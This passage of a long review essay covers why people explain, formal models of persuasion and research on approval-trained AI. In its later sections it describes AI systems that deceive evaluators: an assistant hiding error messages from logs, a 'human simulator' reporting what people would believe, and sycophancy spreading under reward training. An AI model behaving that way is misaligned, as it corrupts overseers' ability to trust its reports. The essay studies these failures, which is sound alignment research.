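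He objects that the justificatory function is an incomplete explanation of why people give reasons. Saying that they do it to manage their reputations is, he thinks, like saying that people sleep in order to rest, which doesn't explain what rest is good for. He doesn't see how the reasons people give could help anyone decide whom to trust if they aren't the reasons those people acted on.

### Explanation as cooperative conversation

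Speakers and listeners often want the same thing. In 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton argued that people always explain something to someone, so explanations follow the ordinary rules of conversation. He took these rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as the listener needs but no more. Under these rules, a true answer can still be a bad explanation if it tells the listener something she already knows or can't use.

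*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) discusses an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician might say that the victim died of multiple haemorrhage. A barrister might blame the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and a town planner the tall shrubbery at the bend. They may all be right. Harding and colleagues think each picks the cause that matters to the people they are likely to be talking to. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the injuries would not help.

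The three researchers turn this idea into a mathematical model, which they introduce with an example. Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, and her friend Bob asks why. "I was just in Rome!" she says. In the model, Bob knows that Alice gets a tan if she goes to Rome and it is sunny there, or if she goes to a tanning salon. Five combinations of these three conditions would leave her tanned, and he doesn't know which one occurred.

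Harding and colleagues don't specify the probabilities. Suppose that before Bob saw her, he thought there was a 20% chance she had been to Rome, a 70% chance it was sunny there and a 10% chance she had been to a salon, each independent of the others. The table gives his beliefs before and after her answer, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Went to Rome | Sunny in Rome | Went to a salon | After Bob sees the tan | After Alice's answer |
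|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 11% | 0% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3% | 0% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 25% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 56% | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6% | 10% |

In the model, a "because" answer is true only if the thing it cites was a cause. Going to Rome could cause a tan only if it was sunny there, so Bob can rule out the first three rows. He learns that Rome was sunny, although Alice didn't say so, and the chance that she went to a salon drops from 44% to 10%. If he had already known that it rained in Rome all week, her answer would have been no help, because it would have fitted none of the remaining possibilities.

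Alice chooses her answer by considering what Bob will do with it. In the model, Bob has to choose an action, and each action brings a reward that depends on the facts. An explanation is good to the extent that it improves his reward:

$$\text{Goodness}(m) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid m)\,R(a) - \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,R(a)$$

Here $m$ is the explanation and $R(a)$ is the actual reward from action $a$. Bob takes that action with probability $\pi(a \mid m)$ if he hears the explanation and $\pi_0(a)$ if he doesn't.

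Suppose Bob is worried about tanning salons and wondering whether to warn Alice about them. A warning is worth 2 points if she has been to one and −1 if she hasn't, and keeping quiet is worth 0. Before Alice answers, a warning has an expected value of about 0.3, so he would give it. Her answer lowers that to −0.7, so he keeps quiet. If she had in fact only been to Rome, her answer has saved him a point, so its goodness is 1. Bob can rule out a salon completely if Alice knows what he is wondering about and wants to help, because she would have mentioned going to one.

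This last inference is safe only if Alice is cooperative, which the model assumes. Suppose she went to both Rome and a salon and doesn't want to hear a warning. "I was in Rome" is then true, since the model counts both causes when either alone would have been enough, but it also stops Bob from bringing up salons. The more he trusts her to tell him what he needs to know, the more her answer misleads him.

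In the model, Alice picks whichever answer leads Bob to act best. She needs no separate rule to tell the truth, because true answers usually help him most. Harding and colleagues say that later work could drop the assumption that speakers are cooperative. If Alice were rewarded for Bob's rating of her answer instead of the results of his actions, she would have no reason to prefer a true answer when he couldn't tell it from a false one.

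For cases where a speaker doesn't know what the listener needs, Harding and colleagues suppose that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome. In their model, the listener picks one factor to change and scores a point whenever changing it would make a difference. This gives a new account of why people explain a forest fire by the campfire and not by the oxygen. If a fire needs both, and oxygen is present 99% of the time and a campfire 5% of the time, then changing whether there is a campfire makes a difference 99% of the time, while changing whether there is oxygen does so only 5% of the time. A helpful speaker will therefore mention the campfire.

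Lombrozo and Carey would expect the same answer. But the model also predicts that people will mention the more common of two causes when either would have been enough. Harding and colleagues cite experiments that found both preferences. Their account keeps the idea that explanations are valuable for prediction and control, and adds that what a speaker should say depends on what the listener knows and wants to do.

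### Learning from one's own behaviour

People also explain their own acts to themselves, often inaccurately. Rationalisation means explaining an act afterwards by citing beliefs and desires that would have made it reasonable, whether or not the person had them at the time. Psychologists usually treat it as a failing, but Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that it is a "useful fiction", because it can teach people things they knew only implicitly.

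Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms, with little or no reasoning. Cushman thinks these influences are mostly beneficial, since natural selection shaped the instincts, past rewards shaped the habits and cultural evolution shaped the norms. They therefore contain information that a person's explicit beliefs may lack. Suppose a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that many snakes are venomous. When she tries to make sense of her reaction, she concludes that snakes are dangerous. That belief didn't cause her to recoil, but she can use it the next time she plans a walk.

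She might instead have concluded that snakes shoot crossbows, which would also make sense of recoiling. Cushman's answer uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs:

$$P(\text{belief} \mid \text{act}) \propto P(\text{act} \mid \text{belief}) \times P(\text{belief})$$

Either belief would make recoiling likely, so the first term on the right doesn't distinguish between them. The second term does, because she already knows that animals can't use crossbows. Cushman claims only that rationalising approximates this calculation, not that people actually do it.

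His example for norms is a Fijian taboo that forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, but some are harmless relatives. Most mothers follow the taboo because it is the norm, without knowing exactly what the risks are. If a mother explains her own behaviour by supposing that the fish are dangerous, she will usually be right, and she can work out that she shouldn't feed them to her baby either. She will be wrong about the harmless species, but she loses little by avoiding them.

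These explanations are unfaithful, but their claims about snakes and fish are mostly true. Rationalising can also lead people to false beliefs. Cushman imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and goes to the living room by mistake. It would be foolish for this person to conclude that the cookies must be in the living room. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen between holiday destinations such as Greece and Thailand. People came to prefer the one they thought they had chosen, although they had learned nothing about either country. Cushman accepts that rationalising can fail but argues that it is useful on average. His argument is easier to believe about snakes than about the mechanic. If the mechanic skipped the inspection because he was in a hurry, then persuading himself that the belt looked fine gives him a false belief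 about the belt.

Cushman thinks that theories of persuasion probably explain part of what rationalisation is for, and that his own theory explains another part. The commentary *Letting rationalizations out of the box* (2020) objects that he leaves out many of rationalisation's interpersonal aspects. Another commentary, *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy* (Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka, 2020), suggests that rationalising is useful largely because it makes people more predictable to one another.

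Their suggestion may also answer Dogramaci's question about how made-up reasons could help anyone decide whom to trust. Once the mechanic has told customers that he leaves belts alone only when they look fine, they can complain if he leaves a frayed one. If the prospect of complaints makes him start checking belts, his explanation will predict his future work fairly well, even though it was false about his past work. But this works only if customers can find out what he does.

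### Where the theories agree and disagree

The theories conflict less than they seem to. Mercier and Sperber make no claim about how people discover causes, so the drive to find causes that Gopnik proposes could supply the explanations people choose among when they talk. Someone could look for a cause out of curiosity and then describe it in a way that makes them look good. Infants' exploration of surprising objects is therefore not evidence against the argumentative theory, nor are adults' excuses evidence against Gopnik's.

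The theories make different predictions when the explainer has something to lose. Suppose the mechanic suspects that he missed a frayed belt. If he explains mainly to predict and control events, his own mistakes are among the most useful causes to identify, because he can avoid repeating them. He should then be willing to blame himself, at least in private. A perfectly cooperative speaker would also tell the owner, if it would help her decide where to take her car next time. The justificatory theory predicts that the mechanic will cite something outside his control, especially if she might blame him.

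Cushman's theory also allows the mechanic to invent a good reason for what he did, but it predicts that he will do so whether or not anyone is going to ask. Comparing what people say in public with what they believe in private does less to separate the two theories than it might seem to, because Mercier and Sperber expect people to prepare reasons for challenges that may never come. A better test would vary whether the act contained any useful information, because under Cushman's theory people have a reason to learn from their instincts and habits, but not from accidents.

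The two theories also differ on whether it matters whose explanation it is. If people are satisfied by explanations that seem to teach them something, as Lombrozo and Liquin propose, they should judge an explanation about equally whether it is their own or someone else's. The argumentative theory predicts that people will accept a weak reason when they come up with it themselves and reject it when it comes from someone they disagree with.

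Finally, the theories differ on what makes explanations better. Those centred on prediction and control attribute improvement mainly to results, while the argumentative theory attributes it mainly to listeners who disagree and know enough to object. Either could improve the explanations of a model trained on approval, but the first requires waiting for results before training on them, and the second requires evaluators who can find the flaws in a good-sounding answer.

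## Formal models of when convincing and true explanations come apart

Listeners often know the facts already and rely on someone else to explain them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) describes this kind of persuasion mathematically. In the model, the speaker cannot hide or change the facts and can only propose an explanation of how they came about. The listener compares the explanations she has heard with any she started with, and adopts the one with the highest fit, which is the probability of the known facts under that explanation.

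### The explanation that fits best

Suppose an investor wants to know whether a fund manager is good. Half of all managers are good. Good managers succeed in 70% of years and bad ones in 30%. This manager failed for three years and then succeeded for two. Each manager's chance of success is actually the same every year, but this one tells the investor that the method changed after year three and that the earlier results were coin flips.

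To find the fit of either story, one works out how probable the record would be for a good manager and for a bad one, then averages the two using the investor's prior beliefs:

$$\text{Fit}(m) = \sum_\omega P(\text{record} \mid \omega, m)\,P(\omega)$$

Here $m$ is the explanation and $\omega$ is whether the manager is good or bad, which is what the investor wants to know. The table applies the formula to these two stories and to three more extreme ones.

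| Explanation of the record | Probability of the record if the manager is good | Probability if the manager is bad | Fit | Resulting chance of a good manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The success rate never changed (true) | 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.013 | 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.30 |
| The method changed after year three | 0.5³ × 0.7² = 0.061 | 0.5³ × 0.3² = 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.84 |
| Good managers always have this record and bad ones never do | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
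| Any manager would have had this record | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All bad managers have this record, and so do three in seven good ones | 0.43 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

The manager's story fits the results better than the true one does, so the investor adopts it and puts the chance that the manager is good at 84%, when it should be 30%. The true story fits badly because it attributes much of the results to chance, and any particular run of luck is improbable. The manager also chose the turning point after seeing the results, which made the manager's story fit better.

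The business bestseller *Good to Great* is a real example. In it, Jim Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for fifteen years and set out what had made them great. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a leap in quality explained thirty years of the companies' returns eight times better than random variation around a constant average did. In the nearly twenty years after the book came out, the companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, the leap explained the returns less well than random variation did.

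### Fit against movement

A persuader can't make people believe just anything, because the better an explanation fits, the less it can change their minds. If an explanation makes the facts unsurprising, the facts have little to teach. Schwartzstein and Sunderam measure movement by comparing the listener's new beliefs with her old ones. They divide the new probability of each possibility by the old one and take the largest result. The manager's story raises the chance of a good manager from 50% to 84%, a movement of about 1.7. They prove that the best fit any explanation can have, if it leads to a given belief, is

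$$\text{Fit} = \frac{1}{\text{Movement}}$$

An explanation that raises the investor's belief to 84% can therefore have a fit of at most about 0.59. The same limit is why nobody can persuade a basketball fan that making one free throw shows a player is the next LeBron James. If only future stars made free throws, successful free throws would be extremely rare, but the fan knows they are common.

In the manager's case, this limit hardly matters. An explanation that makes the investor certain the manager is good can have a fit of up to 0.50, far above the true story's 0.022. If she is willing to entertain something as contrived as the third row of the table, the true story won't keep her from being misled. More data of the same kind would make the problem worse, because the true story's fit falls with every chance result it must account for. Data that she can read in only one way would help,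 because every explanation would have to be consistent with it.

The investor has some reason to judge stories by their fit, since statisticians also compare explanations by how probable they make the data. Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, connects this rule with "inference to the best explanation", the philosophical view that people should accept the hypothesis that best explains what they observe. Her mistake is to ignore how plausible each story was beforehand. If the investor thought only one manager in ten ever changed method, she could multiply the fit of the manager's story by 0.1 and that of the true story by 0.9. The true story would then be about five times as probable as the manager's. Schwartzstein and Sunderam leave such judgements out of their main model because they assume that listeners have not considered the explanations before hearing them.

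They also assume that listeners ignore the speaker's interests, but this matters less than one might expect. If the investor accepted the manager's story only when it fitted twice as well as her own, she would reject it, since it fits 1.6 times as well. But the same suspicion would make her reject some sound explanations, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that scepticism tends to make listeners less responsive to all data. Combining the stories does not help much either. An investor who averaged their conclusions, weighting each by its fit, would still put the chance of a good manager at 64%. The economists Kai Barron and Tilman Fries have tested whether people really prefer the best-fitting explanation.

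### When persuaders compete

A second speaker with the opposite aim can cancel the first speaker's influence without leading the listener to the truth. Suppose a rival firm wants the investor to think badly of the manager. Any explanation that raises her estimate above 50% has a fit below 1, so the rival can beat it with an explanation that has a fit of 1, namely that any manager would have had this record. The manager can use the same reply against any explanation that lowers her estimate. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if the listener will entertain any explanation, and two persuaders want to move her in opposite directions, the only stable outcome is that she keeps her original belief. The investor ends up at 50%, which is closer to the correct 30% than 84% is, but she has learned nothing from five years of results.

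The mechanic's remark that timing belts "go without warning at this mileage" works in a similar way. If the belt would have snapped no matter who had serviced the car, the breakdown is no evidence against the mechanic.

Mercier and Sperber expect that argument between people who disagree will usually favour the truth, because they assume that listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones. But in the economists' model, listeners can judge only fit, and the best-fitting explanation is one that makes everything look inevitable. Debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, therefore depends on the judge having grounds other than fit for rejecting an explanation.

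A speaker who wants the listener to believe the right thing may still do better with a false explanation. The false explanation in the last row of the table leads the investor to the correct estimate of 30%, but fits the data about 32 times better than the true one. The manager can raise her estimate to at most 70% against that explanation, whereas he could make her certain he was good against the true one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that climate scientists face this disadvantage if they feel obliged to say that some variation in temperature is probably noise. So rewarding a speaker whenever listeners reach correct conclusions would not guarantee true explanations.

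Persuasion is also easier in private because a public explanation has to work on people with different prior beliefs. An explanation that persuades an optimist may not persuade a pessimist. A chatbot talks to its users one at a time, so it could tailor its explanations to each of them if it learned to do so in training.

The manager knew what the listener had seen, but Aina shows that a speaker can persuade without knowing this. Before an election, a politician can tell voters both that the system is fair and that his opponents may rig it. Voters who expect him to win will find the first account more plausible if he wins and the second more plausible if he loses. Either way, they become more confident that he is the rightful winner. The speaker usually can't produce every combination of beliefs, because after one outcome the listener may adopt the explanation meant for another. But if there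 are only two possibilities and the listener initially thinks they are equally likely, he can lead her to any belief he likes, whatever she sees.

### Persuasion by trial and error

The speakers in these models want something from their listeners. Training could teach a language model to persuade even if it has no such goal. Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that trial and error works well for goals that people can easily measure over short periods. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. But they can't learn by trial and error how to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because nobody can quickly observe whether electing her would lead to the kind of society he wants.

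Christiano, an AI safety researcher, lists several pairs of goals in which one is easy to measure and the other is hard, including "Persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true", an example he credits to Wei Dai. He expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. For a while, people would notice when a measure had gone wrong and replace it. He fears that they would eventually need help from automated systems that had also been trained on easily measured goals.

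The contrast between persuading someone and helping them find the truth is less sharp when they can test the explanation. If a model explains why a program crashed, the user can make the suggested change and run the program again, so both are easy to measure. The contrast is much sharper for explanations of why a marriage failed or a country went to war, because a rater can't test them this way.

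### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that even if developers avoid this problem by training a model only on questions whose answers people know, the model could still learn to give the answers people would believe. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted footage looks good. But a thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good.

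To predict the tampered picture correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that someone will tamper with the camera. The developers therefore train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the system has worked out. They use simple cases in which people can tell what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training:

- A "direct translator" takes what the system has worked out and puts it in human terms.
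- A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases, people's conclusions are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. When a thief fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is still there. If the people labelling the training cases make any mistakes, training will favour the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

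Asking the reporter whether it is honest would not help because, as *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, a model that gives the answers people are likely to believe will say that it is. The Alignment Research Center, which published the three researchers' work, later discussed a cleverer idea in its *ELK prize results*. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while a translator's answer depends on what really happened, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

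Training wouldn't necessarily produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case. They also think translating may be the most natural way to answer, since the system has already worked out what happened. Simulating a person sounds harder to learn because it needs a detailed model of how people reason, but a language model trained on human writing may already have much of one. If a human simulator had to explain its own answers, it would give the reasons a person would expect, which would be convincing but would match how it reached those answers only by chance.

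### Evaluators who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who judge a system's work without seeing all of it. In one example, an assistant tries to install some software and fails. It can leave the error message in the log or hide it. An evaluator who sees a clean log does not know whether the assistant hid an error or never tried to install the software.

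Suppose the evaluator gives a visible error a score of −5, an untouched computer 0, and a hidden failure −7, because it is harder to fix. If she thinks a clean log means an untouched computer 80% of the time, she values it at

$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-7) = -1.4$$

This is better than −5, so she prefers the clean log and training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. If she thought a clean log meant an untouched computer only 20% of the time, she would value it at −5.6 and would prefer the honest error message. Training maximises how good the work looks to someone with her beliefs.

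Lang and colleagues consider cases in which the same events always look the same to the evaluator. They prove that if training on her judgements leads to worse behaviour than she would really want, the system does at least one of two things. It makes her overestimate its work more than she otherwise would, which they call deceptive inflation, or it accepts worse results to keep her from underestimating its work, which they call overjustification. In their example of overjustification, an assistant clutters its output with overly detailed logs.

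Overjustification is easy to overlook because everything the assistant reports may be true. It is also one way approval training can produce something like a drive to explain. If raters can't tell that an answer is good unless the model explains it, training will reward the explaining itself.

Lang and colleagues note that neither problem arises if the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly. An evaluator who knew that the assistant always hid its errors after a failed installation would rate the clean log −7. This is an extreme form of epistemic vigilance, and Lang and colleagues call the case unrealistic. Raters who learn some of a model's habits might still get part of the benefit.

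### How training spreads a convincing falsehood

A model does not have to simulate anyone for training to make its explanations more convincing and less true. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens to the mix of answers a model gives. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

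Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the starting, or base, model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ is the answer's reward. Dividing by $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes towards reward, and it is larger when the penalty for drifting from the base model is weaker.

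Now let $g$ be 1 for answers that have some attribute, such as agreeing with the user's mistake, and 0 for the rest. The attribute's share of the answers changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

If answers with the attribute tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$ than answers without it, the covariance is positive and the attribute spreads. Biologists use an equation of the same form, the Price equation, to describe how a trait spreads through a population when organisms with the trait tend to have more offspring.

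The theorem applies to any attribute, so it can describe explanations that are false but polished. Suppose these make up 30% of a model's outputs and earn a reward of 1.5, while the true explanations earn 1. With $\beta = 2$, the false share becomes

$$\frac{0.3\,e^{3}}{0.3\,e^{3} + 0.7\,e^{2}} \approx 0.54$$

Training has raised the share of false explanations from 30% to 54%. If raters check the explanations and cut the reward for false ones to 0.5, the same calculation gives 14%. Only the raters' ability to catch errors differs between the two cases.

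Only a mild preference is needed for this. Under the usual formula for fitting a reward model, if the false explanation's reward is 0.5 higher than the true one's, raters choose the false one 62% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices, which kind of answer gets the higher average reward depends only on comparisons between the two kinds. They suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because the raters share the user's mistake. They therefore predict more sycophancy when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

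Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In the example, before raters check, a false explanation always scores higher than a true one, so the developer keeps a false explanation whenever at least one appears. With four answers, that happens 76% of the time. After raters check, the developer keeps a false explanation only if all four are false, which happens less than 1% of the time.

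### When checking misses a few

When training is strong, average rewards can be a misleading guide to whether false explanations will become rarer. Suppose that checking catches 90% of false explanations, which then earn 0.5, but the other 10% are so convincing that they earn 2.5. False explanations now earn 0.7 on average, less than the 1 that true ones earn. Weak training ($\beta = 0.2$) reduces the false share from 30% to 29%, but stronger training ($\beta = 2$) raises it to 50%, and most of those false explanations are ones that checking missed.

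Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. Developers might see falsehoods decline early in training and conclude that checking worked, even though more training would bring them back in a form that raters can't detect.

### The agreement penalty

To keep training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that works for a given prompt is

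$$c = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the base model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average among its correcting answers. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the result of ordinary training the least.

In the first example, a similar penalty on false explanations would be $\frac{1}{2}\ln(e^3/e^2) = 0.5$. It would cancel their advantage and hold their share at 30%, the same as in the base model.

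The penalty also requires developers to know which of the users' beliefs are false and to detect when a model agrees with those beliefs. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement can be implicit, and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Penalizing false explanations in general would be harder, because developers would need a way to tell them from true ones. If they had one, they could reward true explanations directly.

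### From reward to motive

These calculations assume that convincing falsehoods get higher rewards than the truth, but often they don't. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added signs that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they used publicly available reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and correction scored higher for the rest. When they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher on average and less common on the others.

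Approval therefore favoured the truth more often than not, at least on questions with known answers. It may do so less often for explanations, because a rater who can look up a fact may still be unable to check why it is so. A model could also become more truthful on some subjects and less truthful on others, which an average would hide.

Training also changes little if the base model almost never gives false but polished explanations. In the original example, training multiplies the odds of a false explanation by about 2.7, whatever the starting share. If false explanations start at 1% of outputs instead of 30%, they rise only to 2.7%. A model that knows a subject well may therefore be fairly safe from this effect. But if the rare false explanations were so appealing that they earned a reward of 4, their share would rise from 1% to 80%.

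The formulas also assume that reward models learn from unlimited data and that training finds the exact optimum. Neither is true of real training, so the percentages show the direction in which training pushes models but are not forecasts. Experiments that train models can show how much of the effect remains in practice.

Even if training makes convincing falsehoods more common, the model need not be trying to convince anyone. The covariance theorem is only about how often a model gives each kind of answer. A model might come to give more polished explanations because it has picked up a confident style that raters like, without representing what its listener will believe. Convincing people could then be the style's function in the selected-effects sense, since training kept the style because it convinced people, even though the model had no motive to convince them.

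A human simulator would be closer to having an aim to convince than a model with a confident style, because it chooses its answers by predicting what people will accept. The two would be hard to tell apart on the kinds of question used in training, but they should differ when the audience changes. The model with a confident style would tend to give everyone the same polished explanation, while the human simulator would change its explanation when told that its listeners believed something else.

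## Experiments on people who give explanations

Many experiments on explaining involve hardly any audience, whereas models of persuasion include a listener to persuade. In some experiments, psychologists ask people to explain something to themselves and then test what they have learned. Other researchers have studied the reasons people give for their own choices, and a few have varied who will hear those reasons.

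### Explaining to oneself

In 1989, Michelene Chi and her colleagues listened to eight college students talk through worked examples in a physics textbook. The four who later did better on the problems, averaging 82% against 46%, had also explained more to themselves, with 15.3 explanations per example against 2.8. But better students may simply explain more. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) reports a follow-up experiment in which the researchers prompted fourteen eighth-graders to explain what they understood after each sentence of a passage about the circulatory system. Ten others read the passage twice. The prompted group's test scores improved more from before the reading to after it. The prompted students who explained most all ended up with a correct picture of how blood circulates, but this comparison has the same weakness as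 the 1989 study, because the researchers didn't control how much each student explained.

Later studies mostly confirm the benefit. In 2018, Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons and found that prompts to explain raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations on average. An average student in the prompted groups would therefore score higher than about 71% of the students in the other groups. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a short review for teachers, breaks down the results by type of prompt. The effect was 0.68 when the prompt asked students to explain and 0.42 when it asked them to justify. These figures come from different studies with different tasks, so they don't establish that justifying teaches people less. Effects were also larger when students were studying a text (0.79) than when solving problems (0.48), so the type of task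 could account for some of the gap.

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested what explaining helps people notice. They showed 150 people eight robots of two kinds, called glorps and drents. Body shape was an obvious clue to a robot's kind, but it was wrong for two of the eight. Foot shape was a subtler clue that worked for all eight, with glorps having pointy feet and drents flat ones. Half the participants explained why each robot might be of its kind, and the other half described it. Of the 75 explainers, 26 found the rule about feet, compared with 6 of the 75 describers. The describers mentioned feet more often, so the explainers hadn't succeeded just by looking at the feet more. Describers were better at remembering most of the robots.

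Being asked to explain might make people suspect that there is a rule to find. In a second experiment, Williams and Lombrozo told everyone in advance that they would have to classify new robots, and asked the comparison group to think aloud. Of the 120 people who explained, 48 found the rule about feet, compared with 16 of the 120 who thought aloud.

Explaining has similar effects on children. According to Liquin and Lombrozo, preschoolers who explain what they see, instead of just reporting it, are more likely to learn broad and simple causal rules. Five- and six-year-olds who explain parts of a story are more likely to grasp its lesson. Whose answer the child explains may also matter. In a 1995 study, Robert Siegler taught five-year-olds that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are. He told all the children whether their answers were right, but he also asked some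 to explain their own reasoning and others to explain how the experimenter had reached the correct answer. Those who explained the experimenter's reasoning learned the most, perhaps because children who explain their own answers are sometimes defending a mistake.

### When explaining gets in the way

If explaining makes people look for patterns, it should make learning harder when the patterns have exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in *The Hazards of Explanation* by asking 240 people to sort ten vehicles into two categories. Vehicles in one category generally suited cold climates, and those in the other generally suited warm ones. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so people could learn the categories perfectly by memorising the colours. For some participants the climate pattern always held, while others saw two exceptions in every round.

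When there were exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never sorted all ten correctly in the 15 rounds allowed, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers had learned more about climate and less about colour. When there were no exceptions, explaining didn't significantly speed up learning.

In the second experiment, participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted this either perfectly or with exceptions. Some participants explained each person's behaviour as they studied, while the others expected to explain it later. When the pattern had exceptions, those who explained as they studied made more errors than those who expected to explain later, mainly about the people who broke the pattern. They were still making more of these errors in the fifth and last round, after seeing the correct answer for each person four times.

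Williams and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Deanna Kuhn and Jessica Katz, in which students practised explaining causal claims. Afterwards, the students were more likely to defend such claims by describing how the cause might work, and to ignore evidence about whether cause and effect went together. This casts doubt on the view that explanation serves prediction and control, since people need that sort of evidence to tell whether an explanation is true.

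One possible reason is that explaining helps people think of ideas without helping them check those ideas. The 2020 study *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* tested the two steps separately in a category-learning task. Explaining made people more likely to come up with broad, abstract hypotheses, but it did not change how well they judged a hypothesis against the evidence.

### Reasons that came after the choice

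When people explain their own choices, they may not know what caused them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but when the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about things like the knit and the weave. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

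The shoppers may have been less wrong than they seem. If people inspect the row from left to right and the last pair tends to look best, "the knit seemed finer" could be an honest and accurate report of what they noticed, even though the pair's position caused them to notice it. Nisbett and Wilson's better argument was that people asked to guess what would influence someone in a given situation often give the same answers as people who were in it. This suggests that both groups rely on common beliefs about what influences people. A report based on such a belief will be faithful when the belief happens to be right.

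In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues designed an experiment in which some of the reasons people gave had to be wrong. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason, but in a few trials they used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. When they didn't notice, they explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only that face had. Their explanations were much like those they gave for real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

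The experiment shows that a fluent and specific reason is poor evidence of faithfulness, because people can produce one for a choice they never made. It doesn't show that people also make up the reasons for their real choices. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) lists successful versions with political opinions, financial decisions, tastes, smells and sounds. In one version, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a survey about morality. Many missed the change and argued in detail for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

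### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche and colleagues used the same trick to test the prediction that people examine their own arguments less critically than other people's. They gave 237 people five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from someone else, and could change their answers. For one problem, the researchers showed participants their own answer and argument and told them they had originally chosen a different answer.

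Just under half failed to notice. Of these, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% for right ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, measured how critical people were while writing their arguments. They gave a quick answer, then had to argue for it and could change it. They changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, which is not a significant difference. Later, those who missed the switch rejected 69% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

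These results fit the argumentative theory well, but there are reasons for caution. In both experiments, about half the participants said they had noticed the trick, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Those people had been more likely to get the problem right, so some of the rest may just not have been paying attention, as Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out. On the second look, participants also chose between two answers instead of five, and one of the two was always correct. That alone could have helped them choose better. Participants also judged arguments imperfectly, rejecting about two in five of their own good ones in favour of wrong answers they mistakenly believed were theirs.

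### Choosing what is easy to defend

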